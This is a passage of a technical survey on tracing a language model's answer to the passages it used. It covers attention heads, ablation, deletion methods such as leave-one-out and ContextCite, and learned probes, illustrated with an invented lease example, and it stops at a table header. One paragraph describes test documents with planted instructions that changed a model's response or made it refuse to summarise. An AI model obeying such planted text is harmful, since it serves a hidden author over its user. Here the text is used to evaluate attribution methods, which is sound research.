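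A short fixed list still poorly represents the heads active at a given moment. For every token, Lin and colleagues ran the model once to see which heads copied from the needle, disabled those heads, and ran it again. Retrieval then almost always failed. Disabling the same number of heads from the fixed list, or at random, impaired it far less. As they disabled more of the active heads, other heads began to copy from the needle, including several from the fixed top 20, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time 20 were disabled. The comparison favours the active heads, because Lin and colleagues chose them after seeing which token the model was about to produce.

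The pattern was similar on HotpotQA, a two-hop question set, where they counted a head as active if enough of its attention fell on the supporting facts. When they used the heads to select text for the model to reread, the one exception was Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest Llama they tried, which had an F1 of 0.54 with a fixed list of heads and 0.50 with the changing one. They suggest that in a model with fewer heads, each head may have to do several jobs.

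In the lease example, one group of heads may therefore fetch "14" and another "days". A fixed list of heads might include the second group but omit the first, even though only the number matters to the landlord.

### Weighing many pieces of evidence

Some questions can't be answered from a single passage, such as whether most of the sixteen inspection reports in a file record a door as open. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used prompts with almost no language to look for the heads responsible for such answers.

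Each prompt contains 200 symbols, some B and some C, followed by a fixed ending. Li and colleagues measured how much the model preferred one answer word to another, such as "yes" to "no", when 150 of the symbols were B and when 50 were. Neither answer is correct. Their only aim was to measure the change in preference between the two cases, Δ, and find the heads that produce it.

They searched for small sets of heads that pass two tests. In the removal test, they set the heads' outputs to zero at the end of the prompt and calculated

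removal = 1 − |Δ with the heads disabled| / |Δ|

The recovery test replaced the heads' outputs with average outputs from prompts with the other count, and checked whether the model's preference moved by the right amount. This second test guards against counting heads whose removal only disrupts the model. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, sets of 1 to 12 heads accounted for between 65.5% and 91.6% of the change, depending on the order of the symbols.

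A later experiment used sentences instead of symbols. The model read sixteen reports about something that could be in one of two states, with wording such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and had to say whether more of them supported one state than the other. Each state word appeared equally often, so the model couldn't succeed by counting "open". It answered 77% correctly. Disabling eight heads found with the symbol prompts lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while disabling random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. Disabling eight heads chosen on the report task itself lowered it by 15.2 points.

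So heads found with meaningless symbols affect answers about sentences. But both tasks have "yes" or "no" answers, and Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether the shared heads process the evidence or only help to write the answer. Some of their other results make the second explanation more likely. Disabling the heads at the symbols' positions, rather than at the end of the prompt, removed less than 6% of the effect. Which heads mattered also depended on the answer words. When the choice was between "cat" and "dog", disabling a set of heads chosen for "various" and "successful" removed only 38% of the effect, while disabling a set chosen for "cat" and "dog" removed 64%.

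### From a set of heads to a passage

Good ablation experiments show that a model needs a particular set of heads to answer from its input, but they provide much less evidence about any single head in the set. Gema and colleagues also tested heads one at a time with activation patching. They copied a single head's output from a run with the needle into a run without it and measured how far the answer recovered. Of the ten best heads by this test, only two were also in the top ten of their own ranking on Qwen3-8B, and three on Gemma-3-12B. They therefore describe their heads as causal collectively.

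Bayram's results show that a test on too few heads can easily miss an effect. He tested 30 of OLMo-2's retrieval heads one at a time, removing an eighth of each head's internal dimensions, and the model's perfect score never changed. He then removed a particular eighth, the dimensions most useful for tracking long distances, from many heads of Qwen2.5-14B at once. Accuracy fell by 0.045 when he did this to 30% of the model's retrieval heads and by 0.975 when he did it to all of them. Which heads count as retrieval heads also depends on the detection method. When Bayram compared two methods on Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap between their lists of heads was 22%.

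Other parts of the model can also hide the effect of a missing head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers disabled one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to compensate. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a different explanation. In a true-or-false task, they gradually weakened the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most. Of 81 later components, 68 changed their contribution in proportion, and 52 of those had been counteracting the signal all along. Removing the signal also removes this counteraction, so the answer changes less than the neurons' importance would suggest. If heads behave in the same way, a small change after disabling one doesn't prove that the model wasn't using it.

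None of this identifies the passage behind a particular answer. Suppose a model answers the landlord's question with "14 days", and a researcher disables its 50 best retrieval heads. The answer would probably disappear whether the model had used both D and X or only X, so the experiment can't show whether it used the definition of arrears. If the answer survived, that would suggest the figure came from memory, although other heads might have fetched it. To find out which clause the heads fetched text from, the researcher has to check where they attended while the model wrote this answer.

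## Locating the passage from attention weights

A model computes attention weights for every token it processes, so reading them takes little extra computation. Several methods add up these weights to rank the passages of a document and return the top few as the source of an answer. The top passage is often the one a human annotator would choose, but an attention head can also give high weight to a passage that didn't produce the answer.

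### From weights to a ranking

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, use a simple recipe. They choose a small set of heads. For each passage p, they add up the attention that p's tokens receive from a token of the question q, then average over the question's tokens and the chosen heads:

R(q, p) = average over heads and question tokens t of Σ a(t, j), summed over the tokens j in p

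They then rank the passages by R. The raw scores can mislead, because a head's weights add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2024) notes that much of the attention goes to a few meaningless tokens, called attention sinks, such as punctuation and the marker that begins the text.

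Zhang and colleagues correct for this by running the model again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracting the second score from the first. Here are some invented scores for the lease:

| Text | Score with the question | Score with "N/A" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening clause, with the first token | 0.62 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| D (definition of arrears) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| N (60 days) | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
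| X (14 days) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Everything else | 0.16 | 0.31 | −0.15 |

The opening clause has the highest raw score, although it only names the landlord and the tenant. X ranks first after the correction. Other methods remove the attention sinks directly. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sets the first token's weight to zero, and Ding and colleagues drop any high-scoring token that has no other high-scoring token nearby.

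Adding up weights also favours long passages. Tran and colleagues instead average over stretches of 144 tokens, while Fu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionRetriever*, use the largest weight on any single token. Averaging can give a long clause a low score even when it contains the decisive word, and taking the maximum can rank an irrelevant clause first because of one heavily weighted word.

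Zhang and colleagues rank clauses by the attention weights from the question's tokens. The model computes these weights before it generates any of the answer, so the ranking is the same whether the model goes on to answer "14 days" or "60 days". The ranking shows which clauses the chosen heads matched with the question, but it can't show which clauses produced the answer.

Ding and colleagues use the answer's tokens, which have a different drawback. When a model generates the "one" in "one million dollars in 2012", it has not yet generated the rest of the amount or the year, so attention at that point may not single out the right passage. Their basic method averages the attention of all heads in one middle layer. With Qwen2-7B, it picked the right passage for 79.4% of answer phrases on one dataset. They then added the attention from related words in the same clause, such as its subject and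 verb. This version did better than GPT-4, which scored 90.6% when asked for the source.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output long before they used the weights on documents of this length. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the dispute. Early studies plotted the weights and found heads that linked verbs to their objects, or "her" to the lawyer it referred to. Many readers took these plots as explanations of the model's output.

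Two papers challenged this in 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes made the model fail. According to Kadem and Zheng, Wiegreffe and Pinter settled the matter later that year by separating plausible explanations from faithful ones and arguing that only an intervention can show that an explanation is faithful.

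Researchers then began removing attention heads and measuring the effect. Michel and colleagues tested all 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, and found that most contributed little. The heads with the highest average weights weren't necessarily the most important. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention, once tested causally, is a partial but useful signal.

### AttnAttrib: tracing an answer with one head

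Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, used interventions to find the important heads first, and only then looked at where those heads attended. They studied questions whose answers appear word for word in the document. For 1,000 factual questions, they had Llama-3-70B write a passage about the subject, and then edited the passages in two ways:

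- For the *copy* set, they replaced the answer with a similar but wrong one. A passage about Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, now says that it is in Africa. A model that answers "Africa" presumably got this from the passage.
- For the *memory* set, they replaced the answer with a dash, so the passage reads "Located in —". A model that answers "Antarctica" has to supply the name itself.

They also made a corrupted version of each prompt by replacing the subject and the answer with unrelated words. Then they used activation patching. They copied the output of one component, such as an attention head, from the corrupted run into the normal run at the last token, and reset all other components to their normal values. This isolates the component's direct effect on the logits. Its score is

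score = 1 − p(A | component patched)

where A is the answer from the normal run. They ranked the components by average score and patched more and more of the top ones together until the score passed a threshold.

They did this for Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, a model with about 3 billion parameters. On the copy set, patching about 10 heads gave a score above 0.95, which means the original answer's average probability fell below 0.05. On the memory set, it took more than 30 heads to reach a relatively high score, and the feed-forward blocks mattered more. Answers from the document therefore seem to depend on a smaller group of heads than answers from memory.

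The two groups of heads overlap more than Basu and colleagues suggest when they call the overlap low. Six of the 14 heads they list for Llama-3-8B's answers from context are also among the 83 they list for its answers from memory.

Basu and colleagues also tested the context components on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages that they hadn't used to find the components. Disabling the components in Llama-3-8B cut its accuracy from 0.84 to 0.12. But the search favours components that act directly on the output, so a head that carried the definition of arrears from D to X in an earlier layer could be essential and still score low. Basu and colleagues looked for components that act through the direct ones, but found no use for them in tracing sources.

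A few of the context heads attend almost entirely to the answer in the passage. To find them, Basu and colleagues computed the entropy of each head's attention over the passage:

entropy = −Σ a log a

The entropy of a head's attention weights is zero when the head attends to a single token, and it rises as the attention spreads out. The AttnAttrib algorithm uses one low-entropy head. For each token of the answer, it finds the sentence containing the token to which that head gives the largest weight. It then ranks these sentences by weight and returns the top few. The model already computes the weights while generating the answer, so the algorithm doesn't need to run it again.

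AttnAttrib agreed with the annotated sources better than several alternatives, including asking the model for its source and searching for the sentence most similar to the answer. It did worse on questions that need several pieces of evidence. For Llama-3-8B, its F1 score (which combines the precision and recall of the sources it returns) was 0.59 on one-hop questions, 0.51 on two-hop and 0.43 on five-hop. On yes-or-no comparison questions, the score was 0.14, but it rose to 0.48 when the model also had to write supporting text.

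Both results make sense for a head that attends to the answer's own words. In the lease, it could attend from "14" to X, but nothing in "14 days" would direct its attention to D. Basu and colleagues found their heads using questions that a single statement answers, and they expect multi-hop questions to yield better heads for such cases.

### The same head when the answer comes from memory

In the memory set, when the model answered from memory, the attribution head still attended strongly to the place in the passage where the answer should have been. In the Vinson Massif example, that place is the dash after "Located in". AttnAttrib would return that sentence as the source of "Antarctica", although it doesn't contain the word.

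Basu and colleagues could also make the model use this location. In three of the attention layers they had linked to answers from context, they multiplied each head's largest match score by 10 before the softmax. The model then gave the passage's token instead of the remembered answer on 92% of the questions. Disabling the feed-forward blocks most important for memory had the same effect on 68%. So the information was available in the passage even when the model's answer came from elsewhere.

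This suggests that a model asked about the lease could produce "14 days" from memory while its attribution head attended to the 14 in X. AttnAttrib would then return X as the source.

The experiment doesn't quite show this, because its memory set is artificial. The head attended to a dash in place of the answer, whereas X contains an answer that agrees with the model's. Real documents rarely have such a gap, and a model might behave differently when the text confirms or contradicts what it remembers. The edited passages also keep other clues. The one about Vinson Massif still mentions the Ellsworth Mountains and an icy landscape, so the model might be drawing partly on the passage when it answers "Antarctica".

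### Choosing heads by the passages they match

Zhang and colleagues instead chose heads using questions for which annotators had marked the relevant passages. They computed each head's total attention from the question to those passages and kept the heads with the highest averages, which they call *query-focused retrieval heads*. The method doesn't need the answers, and 70 questions about long chat histories were enough.

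Most of these heads differ from the ones that Wu and colleagues found by looking for literal copying. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 heads appear in the top 32 of both lists. Disabling the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail almost completely on needle tests, while disabling the 32 copying heads reduced its performance much less.

Zhang and colleagues then used different groups of heads to rank passages in LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. These are the percentages of relevant passages that each group found:

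| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| 16 copying heads | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| 16 query-focused heads | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Even random heads found more than half of the relevant passages, so the choice of heads may contribute less to a good ranking than it seems. Still, the query-focused heads did clearly better than the rest, and the choice was fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the selection on three separate sets of 128 questions, any two sets shared at least 50 of their top 64 heads. Heads they chose using 32,000-token texts also worked about as well on 128,000-token chat histories as heads they chose at the full length.

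The heads transferred to a different task, checking claims about books. The five chapters they ranked highest included 94.6% of the relevant ones for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, and 98.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. But when the models used those chapters to judge the claims, the small one scored only 24.4% and the large one 74.1%.

### Choosing heads by changing the evidence

A head might attend to a passage just because of where it is in the document. To control for this, Tran and colleagues run each test question twice, once with the original document and once with the evidence replaced by other content of the same size. For text, the replacement is an equally long stretch from another document. It occupies the same positions as the evidence, so a head that responds only to position should give both similar attention.

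For each head, they calculate

effect = average attention to the evidence − average attention to its replacement

focus = max(0, 1 − entropy / log N)

where N is the number of document tokens. The head's score is effect × focus, added up over the test questions. Focus is 1 for a head that attends to a single token and 0 for one that spreads its attention evenly.

Suppose one head gives the evidence an average weight of 0.010 and its replacement 0.009, while another gives them 0.006 and 0.001. The first head attends more to the evidence, but the second has five times the effect (a difference of 0.005 rather than 0.001). If their focus is equal, the second head ranks higher.

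Tran and colleagues call this causal mediation analysis, the same name Basu and colleagues use for their method. But Basu and colleagues patched a head and measured the change in the answer's probability, whereas Tran and colleagues changed the evidence and measured the change in a head's attention. Tran and colleagues' test shows that the head responds to the content of the evidence, but not that the head affects the answer.

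They picked eight heads using 90 labelled questions, then tested them on 608 others about PDF documents with text and images. The full set of 49 documents averages about 4,200 words and a dozen images each. The table shows F1 for several methods on Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that reads both text and images:

| Method | Evidence in text | Evidence in an image | Evidence in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for the source | 0.485 | 0.617 | 0.493 |
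| Numbering every passage and asking for citations | 0.764 | 0.601 | 0.544 |
| Heads chosen by their attention alone | 0.595 | 0.712 | 0.521 |
| Heads chosen by changing the evidence | 0.596 | 0.776 | 0.582 |

Changing the evidence made no difference for text but helped when the evidence included an image. For text alone, asking the model for numbered citations worked far better than reading attention. The main advantages of reading attention were its results on images and its speed. It took about 2 seconds per question, compared with 16 for asking the model directly.

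Tran and colleagues also examined the 15 questions with the lowest scores. In eight of them, the method chose a different passage on the same topic. In the other seven, it chose an image almost identical to the annotated one, such as the English version of a poster when the annotation listed the Spanish one. Counting this as an error is harsh, because the model could have got its answer from either poster. Confusing passages on the same topic is a more serious problem for the lease, where N and X both give a notice period in days.

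### Where in the layers the evidence appears

Attention weights in most layers are of little help in locating the relevant passage in a long document. Fu and colleagues ranked paragraphs by attention separately at each layer, using multi-hop questions with annotated intermediate steps. In Llama-3.2-3B, the layers that ranked the annotated paragraphs well were mostly in the second half of the network. Among these, earlier layers tended to attend more to the paragraph for the first step, and later layers to the paragraphs for the steps that depend on it.

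This resembles the order in an evidence path, with D before X. But the pattern is an average over many questions, and Fu and colleagues didn't intervene to check whether the later layers depended on the information the earlier ones had extracted.

They also placed needles at different depths in documents of about 100,000 tokens. About as many heads gave their highest weight to the needle when it was in the middle as when it was elsewhere, although language models often miss information in the middle of a long text, a weakness called "lost in the middle". This suggests that attention may locate a passage even when the model's answer doesn't reflect it.

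Models that read page images show a similar pattern. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, rendered text as page images and gave them to four such models. They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. In roughly the first half of the layers, the evidence received no more attention than the rest of the page. From the middle layers through the final one, it received much more.

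Tran and colleagues found that in Qwen3-VL-30B, which has 48 layers, the best heads for locating images were mostly in layers 22 to 36, while the best heads for text ranged from early to late layers. Only one head ranked in the top four for both.

The models in Zeng and colleagues' study attended to the evidence almost as much when they answered incorrectly as when they answered correctly. To see whether the models could make better use of what they attended to, the researchers enlarged the annotated evidence by half and asked 1,000 questions again. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 219 wrong answers but got 55 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, so its accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models often locate the evidence without using it. But their attention results are averages, so some wrong answers may come from missing one of the two passages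 needed to answer a question.

Enlarging words selected by their attention weights raised F1 on the two-hop questions from 39.7 to 46.9, while enlarging random parts of the page raised it only to 41.8. So the places with high attention contained information that could change the answer, even if the model had not fully used it before the enlargement.

### What high and low weights leave open

Attention can also locate a source for an answer that the model didn't generate. Tran and colleagues tested their method on human annotators' answers to questions about scientific papers. It reached an F1 of 0.554, compared with 0.501 for asking the model for the source. For closed models such as GPT-4, whose attention weights outsiders can't read, Ding and colleagues suggest running the finished answer through an open model and using that model's weights.

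In both cases, the attention weights come from a model reading an answer it did not generate, so they can't show what caused that answer. They can only locate supporting evidence, meaning text that matches the answer.

A low weight doesn't rule a passage out either, as the Eiffel Tower example showed. Fu and colleagues found that attention also tends to miss background passages. For example, if someone asks for Chicago's population at the time of the Great Fire, one passage may give the year of the fire and another the population in that year. The researchers explain that the model has already added the background information to the hidden states of other tokens before it reaches the layers that rank passages well.

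They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits Cai and Cai's experiment, in which a later entry carried the content of an earlier one. To make up for the gap, their retrieval system also searches by sentence similarity and adds every paragraph that mentions an important name. Its average F1 on six sets of single-document questions was 0.55, against 0.41 for the best competing system, but that result can't be attributed to attention alone.

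In the lease, D is the clause that a ranking by attention weight is most likely to miss. If D gets almost no weight, the model may have ignored it, or it may already have attached the definition to the word "arrears" in section 9. The ranking would look the same in both cases.

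## Removing passages and measuring the change

A low attention weight on D is ambiguous, but deleting D comes closer to showing whether it contributed to the answer. If "14 days" becomes less probable without D, the definition probably helped produce the answer, whichever route its information took through the network. However, deletion requires extra runs of the model and can miss the most important passage when the document repeats it.

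### Deleting one passage at a time

*Leave-one-out* deletes each passage in turn, restores it before the next deletion, and scores it by how far the answer's probability fell:

effect of passage i = p(A | C) − p(A | C without i)

As before, C is the document and A is the model's original answer. The model doesn't write a new answer after each deletion. Researchers feed it A and record the probability it assigns to those tokens, which takes one run per deletion. Some papers subtract log-probabilities instead. Here are some invented results for the lease:

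| Deleted clause | Probability of "14 days" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| X (14 days) | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| D (definition of arrears) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| N (60 days) | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The ranking is X, D, N, which is what a lawyer would hope for. The effects add up to 1.07, but the largest possible drop was 0.90, so they can't be read as shares of the answer. The effects of X and D overlap, because a definition of arrears is no use without a clause about arrears, and deleting X therefore also removes most of what D contributes.

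Testing a document with m passages takes m + 1 runs of the model, or 201 for a lease with 200 clauses. In one of the question sets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the Wikipedia articles averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872.

### When the document repeats itself

Suppose the lease ends with a schedule of key terms that repeats X. Deleting either copy alone now leaves the probability at 0.88, because the model can still find the 14 days in the other. Deleting both lowers it to 0.15. (These numbers are invented too.) Leave-one-out never deletes both, so the provision that the answer depends on most looks irrelevant. Each copy gets an effect of 0.02, the same as N, and D ranks highest.

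Anyone who knows about the schedule can delete both copies together. Someone who doesn't would have to try 19,900 pairs of clauses in a 200-clause lease, and even that wouldn't work if there were a third copy.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark of questions about long visual documents. To choose the questions, the benchmark's builders masked each element of a page, looked for the one whose removal made the answer least probable, and discarded ambiguous cases. Of 145 questions answerable from a single page, about a fifth concerned a fact that also appeared elsewhere. The filter had kept only 37% of these questions, compared with 68% of the rest. A benchmark built this way will tend to overstate how well deletion methods work, because it has already dropped many of the questions on which they do worst.

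A more principled remedy is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory. It averages a passage's effect over every order in which one could add the passages to an empty document. If we hold the rest of the lease fixed, X and its copy have only two possible orders. Whichever comes first raises the probability from 0.15 to 0.88, and whichever comes second raises it from 0.88 to 0.90:

Shapley value of X = ½ (0.73 + 0.02) = 0.375

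Each copy gets 0.375, which adds up to the 0.75 that X had alone. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared the two scoring rules on the same learned model of how useful a set of sentences is, and found that leave-one-out badly underrated duplicated supporting sentences. The exact calculation needs every subset of the passages. With 200 clauses there are 2²⁰⁰ subsets, so researchers can only sample them.

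Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*, group passages with nearly the same content and delete each group as a unit. Their system then writes a new answer, several times over to allow for randomness, and compares it with the original:

contribution of a group = 1 − average similarity between the new answers and the original

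This method needs no access to probabilities, so it works with closed models. It measures similarity using sentence embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. These may not be sensitive enough for the lease, since "the landlord must give 14 days' notice" and "the landlord must give 60 days' notice" are nearly the same sentence. The system also uses a setting that exaggerates the differences between contributions when it converts them to percentages, so the percentages are best read as a ranking. Saha Roy and colleagues added this setting because a distribution such as 20% for one group and 16% for each of the others looked uninformative to users.

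Grouping also can't help when the model remembers a fact from training. The model can then answer from memory as it could from the schedule, and nobody can delete that memory. Abbas and colleagues say both kinds of redundancy, within the document and between the document and memory, explain why deletion scores barely distinguished answers taken from the document from those taken from memory.

### ContextCite: deleting at random

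ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes about half the document at a time and uses statistics to work out which passages mattered. Each run begins with a random mask v, a list with a 1 for every passage to keep and a 0 for every passage to delete. Each passage has an even chance of staying. The model then reads what is left, and the researchers record the probability of the original answer:

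f(v) = p(A | passages kept by v)

They convert this to a logit-scaled probability,

g(v) = log [f(v) / (1 − f(v))]

because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1 while the predictions of a linear model do not. After n masks they fit a linear model of the results,

ĝ(v) = b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

and choose b and the weights w to minimise

(1/n) Σ (g(v) − ĝ(v))² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The first sum is the prediction error over the n masks. The second is a penalty, known as LASSO, that sets the weight of most unimportant passages to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attributions.

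The method takes n runs beyond the original one, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256. In one of their examples, 32 masks were enough for a text of 98 sentences, even though the model had 98 unknown weights, because few of the weights mattered. If k of d passages affect the answer, the number of masks needed grows roughly as k log d. Doubling the lease from 200 to 400 clauses would double the number of runs leave-one-out needs but require only about 13% more masks, as long as the answer still depended on the same few clauses. The masked runs can also be done in parallel, and one set of them works for every sentence of a long answer.

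With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity on two small models and three kinds of task. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Some of the most persuasive tests used documents with a planted instruction that changed the model's response, so the cause was known. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, though two of the test sets had only about 20 documents each.

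In one of its failures, ContextCite missed a string of characters that the researchers had hidden in an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make the model refuse to summarise it. ContextCite instead picked out a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire. The researchers then found that the model refused to discuss that sentence even without the planted string, so the method had apparently found a real cause that they hadn't intended.

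### What a linear model gets wrong

Random masks partly solve the redundancy problem, because a quarter of them delete both X and its copy. Suppose only those two passages vary and we ignore the penalty. From the probabilities above, each copy then gets a weight of 1.97, so neither looks irrelevant. The fitted model's predictions are still poor:

| Copies of X in the lease | Invented probability | Linear model's prediction |
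|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| One | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The linear model treats the loss of each copy as equally serious, although most of the damage occurs only when the second copy is deleted too. The problem gets worse with more copies, because a copy makes a large difference only in masks that delete all the others. Half of the masks do this when there are two copies, but only one in sixteen when there are five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to fail when many passages contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few masks and checking whether the fitted model predicts the results for those masks, which would expose the errors in the table.

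The fit also understates D. In the original lease, with a single X, adding D raises the logit-scaled probability by 1.79. If D does nothing once X has gone, its average effect over the masks is half that, or 0.90, and the penalty reduces it further. X's weight would be about 3, so a definition that the answer needs can look like a minor influence. With few masks, it may get no weight at all. *Tokengeist* (2026) tested ContextCite with 64 masks on conversations in which a typical text had 77 sentences. With more weights than measurements, many different sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the penalty selects one with few non-zero weights.

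### Sentences that depend on one another

Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If we delete the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. The deletion removes the fact that Charlie lives in New York, but it also creates a false claim that John sometimes visits San Francisco, and the score mixes the two effects. Contracts contain many such links ("such notice", "subject to section 4").

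Saha Roy and colleagues try to make every passage self-contained by adding the page title, the heading above it, and the passages before and after it. This helps resolve pronouns, but it also copies each passage's text into its neighbours. If a neighbour is also in the prompt, deleting the passage leaves that copy in place.

Smaller units don't solve this. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to single words instead of sentences, it predicted the effects of random deletions less accurately. They suggest that words depend on one another more than sentences do, or that an answer draws on too many words for a sparse model to capture.

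ContextCite can also miss a source when the answer repeats its content. It attributes a sentence of an answer by measuring that sentence's probability while leaving the earlier sentences of the answer in place. Suppose a document gives a man's year of birth and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the date from the document has little effect on the second sentence's probability, because the first sentence still contains 1990. The same could happen to D if the model writes "The tenant is in arrears" before it gives the notice period. *Tokengeist* deals with this by tracing each sentence to its sources and then tracing those sources in turn, which improved ContextCite's results on every measure for every model tested.

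### Getting the same information for less

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to speed up leave-one-out, such as reusing stored internal states between runs, testing large sections before the sentences inside them, and running the deletions on a smaller model. Other researchers have changed what they measure, or have learned to predict the effect of deleting text so that they can stop deleting it.

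Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, keep the deletions of leave-one-out but get more from each run. Instead of recording only the probability of the answer's own tokens, their method, ARC-JSD, compares the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary before and after the deletion. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M,

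JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap at all. A sentence's score is the sum of the divergences over all the tokens of the answer. If "14 days" were a single token and all the remaining probability lay on "60 days", the first table of lease results would give 0.46 bits for X, 0.09 for D and 0.0007 for N.

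On three sets of single-step and multi-step questions, ARC-JSD's top-ranked sentence matched the one annotators had marked more often than other methods' top-ranked sentences did. On the longest of the three sets, the margin averaged about 10.7%. ARC-JSD needs no fitted model, but it takes one run per sentence, so the 32-mask version of ContextCite needs fewer runs for a text of more than 32 sentences. A divergence is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether deleting a sentence raised or lowered the answer's probability. If deleting N made "14 days" more probable, leave-one-out would give N a negative score, but ARC-JSD would give it a positive one, as though N had supported the answer.

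When every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues recommend reporting that the model used no evidence. They take this as a sign that the answer came from memory or that the supplied text was irrelevant. Scores can also be low because the document repeats the evidence. If the model took "arrears" in its everyday sense and relied entirely on X and the schedule, both copies would score near 0.0007 and no other sentence would score higher. Anyone following the recommendation would then wrongly tell the landlord that her lease played no part in the answer.

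*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passages that need testing. It builds on LIME, an older method that also fits a linear model to the effects of random deletions. Its goal is to find the individual words behind a yes-or-no answer about a contract, but a 6,000-word contract has far too many words to test with even 1,000 rounds of random deletion. Focus-LIME therefore runs LIME on a small model first and uses the scores to select the best paragraphs, then the best sentences within them. It then tests the large model by randomly deleting words from only the selected text, leaving the rest of the document in place.

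One test of Focus-LIME measured the average fall in the answer's probability as the top 1 to 100 words were removed. With GPT-4o on legal contracts, the fall was 0.481 for Focus-LIME and 0 for both ordinary LIME and the small model's own explanations. A version of Focus-LIME without the small model did about as well (0.489) but needed more queries to GPT-4o. When Focus-LIME returned twice as many words as lawyers had marked, it included 91% of the lawyers' words.

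If the small model discards a passage in the first stage that the large model used, that passage stays in the prompt throughout the second stage and never gets a score. The problem is worse when a clause is repeated. If the small model keeps X and discards the schedule, the schedule still supports the answer in every run, so X looks unimportant too.

AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, avoids new deletions entirely. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gave every attention head a coefficient θₕ and scored each passage by

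score of passage i = Σₕ θₕ · aₕ(i)

where aₕ(i) is the attention that head h gives to the passage's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. They then adjusted the coefficients until these scores predicted the effects of random deletions. The heads that Zhang and colleagues used for ranking passages came from human-marked evidence, whereas AT2's coefficients come from what happened to the model's own output.

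Training AT2 took 64,000 runs (32 deletions for each of 2,000 examples), as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 answers. Once trained, AT2 scores a new answer in less than half the time of a single run, even when it has to recompute the attention weights. It performed about as well as linear models fitted separately to each answer with many deletions, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as ones learned on the task itself.

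However, AT2 only predicts the effect of deleting a passage, without deleting anything from the document in question. It also uses only the attention from the answer's tokens. If D's content reaches the answer through the hidden states of section 9, no choice of coefficients will identify D from the attention weights on section 9.

### Jevidence

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to System One models, which are language models turned into fast classifiers. They take a document, a question and a fixed set of options, and return a probability for each option in one run, without writing any text.

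Jevidence is a linear probe on attention weights. To train it, Cheng and colleagues first split each document into units, mostly sentences and table rows, and calculated the leave-one-out effect dⱼ of each unit on the probability of the chosen option. They also recorded how much attention every head gave to each unit from the last token of the prompt, and the average from a few tokens just before it. The probe's score for unit j is

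sⱼ = Σₕ θₕ · aₕ(last token, j) + Σₕ φₕ · aₕ(preceding tokens, j)

with two weights to learn per head. Training chooses the weights that make the scores s correlate as closely as possible with the effects d, question by question. For Gemma-4-31B, that means 640 weights for 320 heads. Nearly half of the total weight is negative, so the probe subtracts the attention of many heads instead of adding it.

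The training set had 44,747 questions, mostly about very short documents, and no human labels of evidence. The test set had 3,279 questions from seven datasets, on subjects including contracts, clinical trials, financial reports and government guidance. The median test document had 36 units, compared with 4 in the training set. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method's top-ranked unit was one that annotators had marked. "Tuned" models have had extra training as classifiers.

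| Method | Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-31B, tuned | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, tuned |
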